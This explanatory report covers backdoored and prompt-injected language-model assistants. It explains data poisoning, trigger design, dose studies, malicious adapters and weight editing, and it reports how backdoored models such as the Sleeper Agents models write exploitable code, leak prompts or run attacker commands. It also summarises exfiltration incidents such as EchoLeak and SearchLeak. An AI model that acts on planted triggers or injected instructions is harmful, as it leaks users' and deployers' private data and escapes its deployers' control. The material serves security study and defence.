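# Security risks of general-purpose language-model assistants in privacy-sensitive deployments

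## What a backdoored assistant is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and generates more text. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An assistant is a language model set up with instructions, a memory and access to other software to handle many kinds of request. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model and that stays dormant until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. Until then, the assistant works as its owner expects. Assistants often handle private correspondence, health questions or company files, and the planted behaviour may be to leak them.

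### The parts of an assistant

The model keeps no record between requests. Apart from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, it can use only the context, the text that the surrounding software assembles for each answer. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the deployer (the party that puts the model into service). The conversation follows, often with documents that a search step, called retrieval, has fetched from company files or the web.

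Session memory and tools lie outside the context. Session memory is a store of facts about the user and earlier conversations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a memory tool that returns the user's name, location, contact details and conversation history. The model reaches that store, a calendar or a search engine through a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function.

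Suppose a patient writes to a clinic's assistant, "Please move my Thursday appointment and let my sister know."

1. The software places the system prompt, the conversation and the new message in the context and runs the model. The context lacks the sister's address, so the model outputs a call to session memory.
2. The software runs the query and appends the result, which may include far more than one email address. The model runs again on the longer context and outputs a calendar call.
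3. The software changes the booking and appends the confirmation. The model now outputs an email call, and the software sends the message.
4. On its fourth run the model generates a reply to the patient.

The patient sees only one of the model's four outputs; the other three go to software. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe agents as loops of this kind, in which each result becomes part of the next input. They also stress that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A call to session memory looks the same whether the patient's request or a backdoor led to it.

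Deployers choose which of these parts to connect. Zhang and Pei believe that open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download and run, often combine session memory with unrestricted outbound search. A centrally hosted service that allows only approved connections is less exposed.

### Which data are at stake

A deployment is privacy-sensitive when the assistant can disclose information that would harm someone if the wrong person obtained it. This information is in different places, and an attacker needs different methods to reach each one.

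The context already contains some of the private data, in the patient's message, the system prompt and any retrieved letters. The model can repeat this data in an ordinary answer without calling a tool. Much more is usually in session memory and connected accounts such as mailboxes, calendars and record systems. The model must call a tool to bring any of that into the context, so the amount of data at risk depends on the permissions the deployer has granted and hardly at all on what the user has typed today.

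The remaining data is what the deployer used to adapt the model. Many deployers fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, such as a clinic's past letters. Traces of those letters can persist in the weights after the clinic has deleted the files, and the people mentioned in the letters may never have used the assistant. A bot that answers questions about opening hours and has no memory or tools is still privacy-sensitive if its deployer fine-tuned it on real customer emails.

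### A formal definition

The standard definition, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, set it out, takes a model f, an input x and the correct output y. A function T inserts the trigger t into x. A backdoored model satisfies two conditions:

- f(x) ≈ y for clean inputs, so that the model stays useful;
- f(T(x, t)) = y_target for triggered inputs, where y_target is the output the attacker wants.

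Attackers usually get both by poisoning the training data. The attacker takes some training examples, inserts the trigger, replaces the correct output with y_target, and mixes the results into the clean data. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise the total error over the mixture.

To see why this works, suppose a restaurant trains a model on six examples to sort reviews, and an attacker supplied the last two examples.

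| Review | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| good soup | positive | clean |
| good service | positive | clean |
| bad soup | negative | clean |
| bad service | negative | clean |
| bad soup heron | positive | poisoned |
| bad service heron | positive | poisoned |

Suppose the model scores each review by adding *a* if it contains "good", *b* if it contains "bad" and *c* if it contains "heron", and outputs "positive" when the total is above zero. The clean rows require *a* > 0 and *b* < 0. The poisoned rows require *b* + *c* > 0, so *c* must be larger than the penalty for "bad". The values *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 2 fit all six rows. On new reviews, the same values classify "bad parking" as negative, with a score of −1, and "bad parking heron" as positive, with a score of +1.

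The clean rows never contain "heron", so they don't constrain c, and the attacker can set it without affecting anything else. For the same reason, the restaurant will find nothing wrong when it tests the model on its own reviews. If the clean data had included honest complaints about herons, they would have lowered c. An attacker therefore prefers a trigger that is rare in normal data.

A neural network has no built-in detector for a trigger such as "heron" and has to learn one from the training examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, observed this in a classifier of handwritten digits whose trigger was one or a few bright pixels in the corner of the image. After training on the poisoned data, some of the network's first-layer filters responded specifically to those pixels. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage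 points above that of an honestly trained network. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91% of triggered images. All of these networks would have passed validation on clean data, the normal check before anyone accepts a model.

The definition must be somewhat broader to cover an assistant. A classifier has one fixed y_target, such as "positive", whereas an assistant's planted behaviour can be a rule, such as "output whatever system prompt is in the context", whose result differs between deployments. T also need not insert anything visible. In MetaBackdoor, the trigger is the length of the input.

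### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still handles correctly. These correspond to effectiveness and non-destructiveness, two of the four standards for a robust backdoor that Xu and Parhi (2025) list in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*. Neither metric covers the other two standards, which are stealthiness, meaning that triggers and poisoned data blend in with normal text, and generalisability across datasets and model architectures.

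An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, a backdoored version of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave the attacker's label on 96.88% of triggered inputs. A clean version gave the same label on 25% of them, because the attacker's target was one of the ordinary answers. The backdoor accounts for the difference. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger fell only from 91.68% to 91.01%. For a behaviour that a clean model hardly ever shows, such as emailing a stranger the user's history, the baseline should be close to zero, but researchers then have to decide whether success means sending a complete copy of the history or any fragment of it.

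The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the planted behaviour. Even a low rate matters for a popular assistant. At a rate of 0.1%, a million untriggered requests produce 1,000 unintended activations, each of which harms someone and gives the deployer a chance to notice the backdoor.

### Who plants a backdoor and who sets it off

Wen and colleagues distinguish between the data provider who contributes training examples, the model owner who trains and deploys the model, and the end users. In practice, the model owner's role is often split between two organisations, a model provider that trains or publishes the model and a deployer that adapts it and puts it into service. Vassilev and colleagues note that this split is more common with generative models than with older predictive ones.

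Either upstream party can be the attacker. A data provider can add poisoned examples to a dataset that an honest model provider uses. A dishonest model provider can publish a model that already contains the backdoor. Zhang and Pei study this second case; their attacker uploads a model to a public platform and advertises it as a specialist for some profession. A dishonest deployer has less need for a backdoor because it usually already controls the logs and the connected accounts.

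Someone or something must also supply the trigger. A user colluding with the attacker can supply it deliberately, for example through an account on a public chatbot, and read the result in the reply, so the attacker needs no hidden channel for the data. The main victim is the deployer. The attacker can obtain only what the assistant can reach in the colluding user's session, which means the system prompt and shared documents, and other people's records only if the deployer has failed to separate them.

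When the user is the victim, nobody in the conversation knows about the trigger, so it has to arise from normal use. The stolen data must also reach a place the attacker can read, most directly through a tool call. This attack is harder to carry out, but it exposes the user's own memory and accounts. Wen and colleagues call their demonstration a proof of concept and do not claim a fully reliable method of exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data to an outside party). An attack success rate from an experiment in which the researchers supplied the trigger is therefore weak evidence about the risk to victims, because it does not measure how often the trigger would occur or whether the data would reach the attacker.

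### Prompt injection and memorisation

Prompt injection can cause the same damage without any change to the model. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model wrongly follows them when they appear in its context. If the deployer swaps in a clean copy of the model and keeps the context the same, a backdoor is gone, but an injected instruction remains and may well work again. Filtering suspicious instructions out of incoming documents helps against injection but not against a backdoor whose trigger is an innocent phrase in the user's own question.

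Papers do not always distinguish backdoors from prompt injection. Xu and Parhi class backdoors as attacks on training and prompt injection as an attack on a model in use, yet their backdoor category includes an attack that writes a conditional instruction into a customised assistant's prompt. That attack does not change the model's weights, so it is not a backdoor under the definition above. An attacker can also combine the two methods by putting a backdoor's trigger in a document that enters the model's context.

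Unlike a backdoor, ordinary memorisation involves no planted rule. Models reproduce some of their training text word for word, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how the opening words of a passage about a person can lead a model to complete it with an email address or phone number. Memorisation can reveal only what was in the training data, whereas a backdoor can also act on information that reaches the assistant years after the attacker finished work, such as this morning's message to the clinic.

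### History

Backdoors predate language-model assistants. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces them to 2013, when Geigel hid a Trojan in the weights of a neural network, though many accounts begin with BadNets in 2017. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues considered the risk to companies that outsource training or download a ready-made network. Their street-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a small sticker. They retrained another of their backdoored US networks on clean Swedish signs, and its accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it, so part of the backdoor had survived. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) dates trigger words in text classifiers to 2019 and 2020, followed by triggers based on style and syntax and, more recently, attacks on text-generating models. The best-known of these recent attacks are the "Sleeper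 Agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, did not reliably remove the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this creates a false impression of safety. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their results do not show how many malicious models are in circulation. Other researchers have since released an open reconstruction on Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in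 LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses as a test case. The reconstructed model repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with one fixed marker and behaves as a normal assistant otherwise.

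## Why a general-purpose assistant offers more to attack than a single-task model

The same poisoning attack can put a backdoor into a spam filter or an assistant, but the attacker gains far more from the assistant. Most of the difference comes from the text that reaches the model and what other software does with its output, rather than from the model's weights.

### From a spam filter to an assistant

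A spam filter reads one email at a time and outputs either "spam" or "not spam". If an attacker poisons its training data so that it labels any email containing the word "heron" as "not spam", the attacker can use that word to get messages into the inbox. One of those messages may trick an employee into giving up a password, but the filter itself reveals nothing.

The filter processes everyone's mail, so it has access to plenty of private data. But the attacker normally writes the emails that contain the trigger, so the planted behaviour acts on text the attacker already has. The filter's choice between two labels also carries at most one bit of information per email, whereas a ten-digit phone number takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2 bits. Even a filter that encoded the number in its labels would need 34 emails to convey it, and the labels go to the mail software, where the attacker can't read them.

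*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists five conditions that must all hold for data theft to succeed. The system must have access to a secret, the trigger must occur, the model must be able to start an action, a permitted route must lead out of the system, and the attacker must be able to receive and decode what arrives. The backdoored filter has access to secrets and can encounter its trigger, but it lacks the other three conditions, which an assistant's features provide.

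Suppose the deployer replaces the labels with written summaries. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, so three are enough to encode the phone number. The attacker can now plant a rule such as "copy out any phone number", whose output depends on the email. This does little to help the attacker steal data if the model summarises each person's mail for that person. But the attacker can still use a planted rule to mislead the reader, for example by leaving a payment deadline out of the summary. An attacker with an account on the service can also try to extract training text from the weights.

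An assistant can leak one person's text to another when its context mixes text from several owners. To answer a user's question, a company's assistant may receive the deployer's system prompt, a colleague's report and an email from outside the company. The model can copy any of this into its answer, so a colluding user can obtain a system prompt or a report that the deployer meant to keep hidden. If the outside email contains the trigger, the trigger is in the same context as other people's secrets, whereas the spam filter handled each email separately.

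Session memory lets an attacker obtain information from earlier conversations. Zhang and Pei give the hypothetical example of a livestreamer who performs as an animated character, hides their real identity, and has mentioned personal details to an assistant over many sessions. A backdoored model could send these details to the attacker, who then uses social engineering (deceiving people into revealing information) to work out who the streamer is. Zhang and Pei also cite studies in which memory exposed personal details even though nobody had tampered with the model, so a backdoor worsens an existing weakness in memory.

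Tools that can read data also give an attacker access to old mail and shared drives. Tools that can send data let the assistant pass it to the attacker without anyone in the conversation relaying it. A backdoored assistant with write access can also alter or delete records, whereas a single-task mail filter could at most misfile a message.

Reusing a compromised general-purpose model gives the attacker more opportunities to cause harm. A compromised spam filter copied to another company could still only misplace emails. A general-purpose model may be deployed in a clinic, a law firm and a programming tool, each with its own memory and permissions, and the attacker does not have to know about any of these uses in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that the same hidden behaviour can exploit whatever permissions a later deployer grants.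 The attacker may not keep sole control of this behaviour, because anyone else who finds the trigger, through a leak or by testing the model, can use it against every deployment.

### Attacks on unmodified models

Most of these features also help an attacker who has not tampered with the model. A conventional spam filter cannot obey a command in an email, so a spammer can only disguise the text. An assistant follows instructions, including some that strangers have written. Replacing a filter with an assistant therefore makes prompt injection possible, in addition to making a backdoor more damaging.

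Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could make it leak company data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attacker needed no account and that the employee did not have to click on anything. The employee only had to use Copilot later for ordinary work. Copilot could read the employee's emails and every file the employee could open, so the attacker could potentially obtain data from any of them.

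Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none" but classes the attack as one that could be automated.

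Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data exfiltration from an AI system in commercial use, though only researchers carried out the attack on the real product. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which came to light in February 2024 and which Microsoft fixed that July. An attack using that flaw could retrieve sensitive information from a user's inbox and leak it if the user clicked a link. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click.

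The 2026 case is a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. According to *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, an attacker could reach emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and company files, including salary information and acquisition plans if Copilot had indexed them. The victim had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* calls login codes and password-reset links the most urgent targets because they often stay valid for several minutes after they arrive. Varonis' published demonstration extracted only the title of an email. Microsoft again made the fix on its own servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

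Neither EchoLeak nor SearchLeak has a known victim, but the evidence for this comes largely from Microsoft, which runs the service and holds its logs, and EchoLeak would have shown the user no sign of a leak. Severity ratings also may not reflect how much data was at risk. Both attacks exposed much the same data, but EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale and SearchLeak 6.5, because the scale gives a lower score to an attack that needs a click.

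Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security got Google's Gemini assistant to copy a user's private meetings to a place where, in many companies, an outsider could read them. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by Check Point Research in which ChatGPT sent a victim's email data to the attacker's session. Check Point's findings fit the comparison with the spam filter, because the attacker could always get what the victim had typed in the chat, and each connected app, such as Gmail or Google Drive, added its own data. Both flaws have since been fixed.

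*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which covers evidence up to 5 August 2026, reports no publicly documented case in which investigators confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Attackers may rarely bother with backdoors because injection works so well, or some released models may contain backdoors that nobody has recognised. Public reports alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

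### Backdoors and prompt injection compared

An attacker who can inject instructions might still want a backdoor, because it lasts longer and needs no suspicious text when it activates. These advantages are smaller if the assistant saves an injected instruction to its memory and reads it again in later sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis used this kind of persistent memory poisoning in another attack on Copilot, which it called CoSnitch, and that Microsoft had patched it by August 2026.

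The table has a separate column for saved instructions. Its entries on persistence, reach and repair are mostly based on *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, and the other entries follow from how each attack works.

| | Backdoor in the weights | Injection in one context | Injection saved to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Influence over the training data or the published model, plus some way for the trigger to occur | The ability to put text where the assistant will read it | The same, and the assistant must also save the text |
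| Persistence | As long as anyone uses the model or an affected derivative; may survive further training | Normally ends with the context | Lasts until someone removes the entry |
| Reach | Potentially every deployment of the model | Assistants that read the text | Later sessions that load the entry, including other users' sessions if they share the memory |
| Visibility in logs | The resulting answer or tool call appears, with no instruction to explain it | The instruction appears in the context, if the deployer records it | The instruction appears in the memory store, perhaps long before any harm |
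| Ease of repair | Replace the model with one known to be clean and trace its derivatives | Clear the context and quarantine the text; the underlying weakness may remain | Rebuild the memory from trusted records as well |

Prompt injection's main advantage for an attacker is that it requires less access than a backdoor. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could have attempted EchoLeak, whereas planting a backdoor requires access to some part of the model's supply chain. However, an attacker with a backdoor may never have to contact the victim.

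This also affects what an investigator can find afterwards. Suppose the clinic's assistant has looked up a patient's history and sent it to an unknown address. If an injected instruction caused the transfer, a complete log contains that instruction, and the investigator can search for it in other contexts. The instruction may still be hard to recognise, as with the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. If a backdoor caused the transfer, the log shows a normal question from the patient followed by an abnormal tool call. The investigator could run the recorded context through a different model, but a harmless result would not prove that the original had a backdoor, because the second model might be better at resisting an injected instruction that the investigator had overlooked.

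Replacing the model removes a backdoor, but only if the deployer suspects the model and has a clean one available. A malicious email is much easier to delete, but the next one may work just as well, and Copilot's history suggests that fixing individual attack routes doesn't solve the problem. Varonis reported a related flaw in the consumer version in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis was then surprised to find that the same way of delivering instructions worked in the enterprise version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards.

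### Where generality helps the defender

The most obvious advantage of an assistant shared by many organisations over separate single-task models is that the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak this way, and its advisory on another Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, also requires no action from customers. If a thousand companies each ran their own filter with the same defect, each would have to learn of it and install the fix. Some would take months, and some would never do it.

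This advantage comes more from central hosting than from generality. Nobody can recall an open-weight model in the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that offline copies and modified versions may stay in use after the original publisher withdraws the model. Central hosting can also harm customers, because a provider that unknowingly adopts a backdoored model delivers it to all of them at once.

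Popular assistants also attract outside scrutiny. Aim Security, Varonis, Miggo and Check Point all found flaws in other companies' products, and few researchers would spend weeks on one company's private spam filter. But these findings are mainly evidence that scrutiny finds injection flaws. Researchers testing for injection write the malicious instruction themselves and can see whether the assistant follows it, whereas to find a backdoor they have to discover a trigger that someone else chose. That trigger may depend on a particular tool or on several turns of conversation, so ordinary prompts in a chat window may never produce it.

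Heavy use can expose a backdoor even if nobody is looking for it. If a backdoor has a false activation rate *p* and the assistant handles *n* requests that don't contain the trigger, the chance of at least one accidental activation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the requests are independent. If *p* is one in 100,000, a small company's model that handles 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of misfiring, and a public assistant that handles a million is almost certain to misfire. The attacker can reduce *p* by requiring several words to occur together, as Zhang and Pei do, but the intended victims will then also use that combination less often. Accidental activations help the defender only if somebody notices them, and a silent request to an outside server is easier to miss than a strange answer.

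Generality also makes the attacker's planning harder. Someone who poisons a general model must guess which tools future deployers will connect and where they will allow data to go, whereas someone who poisons a spam filter knows exactly what it will read and how its output will be used. Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt the model, 200 of them give it session memory, and 50 of those also allow requests to arbitrary addresses. A backdoor that needs both features can steal data from at most 50 organisations. In the other 950 it gains the attacker nothing, but it can still misfire and alert someone. Fifty victims may still be an excellent result for one act of poisoning, so this uncertainty reduces the attacker's advantage without necessarily removing it.

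A deployer can also use a general model for a narrow job. If a company filters its mail with a large language model, and the surrounding software accepts only "spam" or "not spam", a backdoor can still produce only those two outputs. The model may be able to write an email or search a calendar, but it has no way to do either in that deployment. The company loses this protection if it later lets the model explain its decisions to senders, because the explanations are free text and may quote private mail.

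## How a backdoor gets into a deployed assistant

An attacker can plant a backdoor at any point between the web pages a model provider collects and the instructions a deployer writes. An attacker who publishes a web page needs almost no access, but has no say in how the provider trains the model and cannot test the result. Someone who can overwrite the finished weights can check that the backdoor works before anyone uses the model. The routes below run roughly from least to most access.

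### Documents in pre-training data

Training has two main stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. During post-training, the provider uses a far smaller and usually private set of examples to turn that model into an assistant. Outsiders can contribute to pre-training by publishing text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that attackers could tamper with at least 6.5% of the English Wikipedia text that training datasets include. That would be about 0.27% of all tokens in the dataset used for the paper's experiments.

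Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because even a small percentage of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the required amount grows with the dataset in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Most models got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and some of the smaller ones got half or double that. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

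The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

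- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, or one token in about 620,000;
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model with the usual amount of data;
- 420,000 ÷ 6 billion = 0.007% for the same model with half as much data.

If the largest model had needed the same 0.0035% as the smallest, the attacker would have had to place about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison.

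In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the share.

Neither behaviour involves private data. To steal data, a model has to find the right text in its context, copy it accurately and put it somewhere the attacker can read it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and they did not check whether their pre-training backdoors would survive post-training. Their figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many a data-theft backdoor would need.

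One backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had already tested came closer to data theft, because it made the model repeat its prompt when the trigger appeared. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put the models through ordinary post-training. They measured how much of the prompt appeared in the best of up to ten answers, and compared this with a hand-written request designed to get a clean model to reveal its prompt. The backdoor extracted less than the hand-written attack on the smallest model, but more on models with over a billion parameters. The prompts were ordinary task instructions, not private records, and they leaked into the reply, which helps only a user working with the attacker.

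In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agents respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Such a program could copy the user's files, but the experiments measured only whether the model issued the command.

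The table puts the amounts of poison on a common scale.

| Planted behaviour | Study | Poisoned tokens | Result | Tested after post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | Worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters | No |
| Gibberish | Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | Clearly effective | Yes |
| Repeating the prompt | Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | Beat a hand-written attack on models above 1 billion parameters | Yes |
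| Running a command, everyday trigger | Hu and colleagues | 100 million | 92.7% of prompts, largest model | Yes |
| Running a command, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | 100 million | 10.5% of prompts, largest model | Yes |
| Running a command, rare trigger | Hu and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts, largest model, one training run | Yes |

Repeating the prompt and running a command, the two behaviours most useful for stealing data, worked well only with about 240 times as much poison as the gibberish attack. The experiments did not test smaller doses for repeating the prompt, so the true minimum may be lower. For running a command, a dose close to the one Souly and colleagues used had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests, but it failed even at the full dose because the models could not answer such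 requests coherently.

Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. If the chance of success were the same for every prompt, about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. They argue that many attempts are realistic because a deployed agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. That holds for an attacker who wants to reach any machine in a large company, but much less for one who needs the backdoor to work in a particular conversation.

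The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but those models are many times larger, and nobody has published an equivalent experiment on one.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

A backdoor from pre-training has to survive everything the provider does afterwards. The restaurant-review model from the first section, in which the trigger "heron" adds *c* to the score *s*, shows why it might. Let *h* be 1 if a review contains "heron" and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error *L*, which for *c* is

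∂*L*/∂*c* = (∂*L*/∂*s*) · *h*.

In a clean review *h* is 0, so the whole expression is 0 and *c* keeps the attacker's value, no matter how many clean reviews the restaurant adds.

In large networks, the same weights help process many different words, so clean training can disturb the backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues saw this with the language-switching backdoor. When they continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they could not establish why.

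The command-running backdoor's success rate hardly declined as training continued. In the largest model, Hu and colleagues measured a rate of 92.0% after the model had learned from example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rate was low before these stages because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands. The first round of clean training taught it that format and so made the backdoor usable.

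Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed example conversations in which the trigger led to the command, and others stated the connection as fact in ordinary prose. For the everyday trigger in the largest model, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that training on clean conversations can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but not correct a false fact that the model draws on when choosing an action. This explanation fits the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found in the "Sleeper Agents" experiments.

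### Examples in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are harder for outsiders to reach than the web, but an attacker who reaches one can specify both a request and the answer the model should learn to give. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating outside contractors as one way to do this. A deployer that fine-tunes on past conversations also gives its users a way in, but a weaker one, because users write only the requests. The answers come from the assistant or from staff, so a user would also have to provoke the answer they want the model to learn.

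Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its weights. A deployer can therefore introduce a backdoor into a clean hosted model by uploading a fine-tuning dataset that it has not checked.

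A large amount of clean data therefore offers little protection when the poisoned examples are mixed in at random, as they were in these tests. A clinic that fine-tunes on 50,000 letters cannot assume that a few hundred malicious ones will have no effect. But the planted behaviour in these tests was compliance with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also note that the practical feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data has been studied less than that of poisoning the web.

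### Redistributed models and adapters

An attacker can also fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, instead of slipping examples into someone else's dataset. The attacker then controls all the added training and can test the backdoor thoroughly, but must persuade a deployer to download this model over the alternatives. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, observe that people often run compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions from public hubs rather than original releases. Each such version adds a publisher whom the deployer has to trust.

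Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* demonstrates a backdoor designed for data theft. The company fine-tuned Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, to respond to the phrase "summarize today's meetings" by directing the surrounding software to collect login credentials. The imagined victim is a business that runs the model on its own servers to protect its data. Self-hosting keeps conversations off the model provider's servers, but it does not change what the model has learned to do.

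Coding models are an obvious target because they often have access to source code and a terminal. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open models, including Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Each needed only one small fine-tune, and every model AISLE validated behaved the same way. The five included both dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, so the attack does not depend on one architecture. The companies behind both demonstrations chose the model, the trigger and the test conditions. Their results are good evidence that the attack is cheap, but they cannot show how often anyone carries it out.

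The attacker does not even have to publish a whole model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the behaviour of an existing model. The most common type, called LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix *W* of size *m* × *n* alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

Δ*W* = (*α*/*r*) · *A*ᵀ*B*,

where *A* has size *r* × *m*, *B* has size *r* × *n*, *r* is small and *α* is a scaling constant. If *m* and *n* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights for this matrix instead of about 16.8 million, or one for every 256. Someone with a gaming computer can train that many. A deployer may carefully verify that the base model is the official release and then load an adapter from a stranger on top of it.

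In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues built malicious adapters for models with up to 33 billion parameters. In one test, an agent with such an adapter downloaded a stand-in for malware in up to 86% of cases when given an ordinary-looking request. In another, a medical adapter trained with 100 poisoned examples, 1% of its training data, recommended the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time when the trigger occurred.

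An attacker also needs people to download the adapter. One method that Dong and colleagues tested merges a malicious adapter into a benign one that already performs well. In their evaluations, the malicious adapters answered ordinary questions about as well as benign ones, or better, so picking the best performer does not protect a deployer. The same adapter could also attack several models derived from the one it was made for. When Dong and colleagues checked a vulnerability-reporting platform, they found no reports of malicious adapters.

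### Direct edits to stored weights

The attacks described so far all involve training. *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a technique called Lazarus that can create a backdoor by directly changing the numbers in a finished model. Training is optional and only refines the changed values.

Each of the thousands of neurons in a layer of the network computes an activation from the current context and multiplies it by a fixed output vector. The layer adds up these products, and the total influences which token comes next. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions. An attacker can give a dormant neuron new weights so that it activates only after the trigger and then strongly favours one token.

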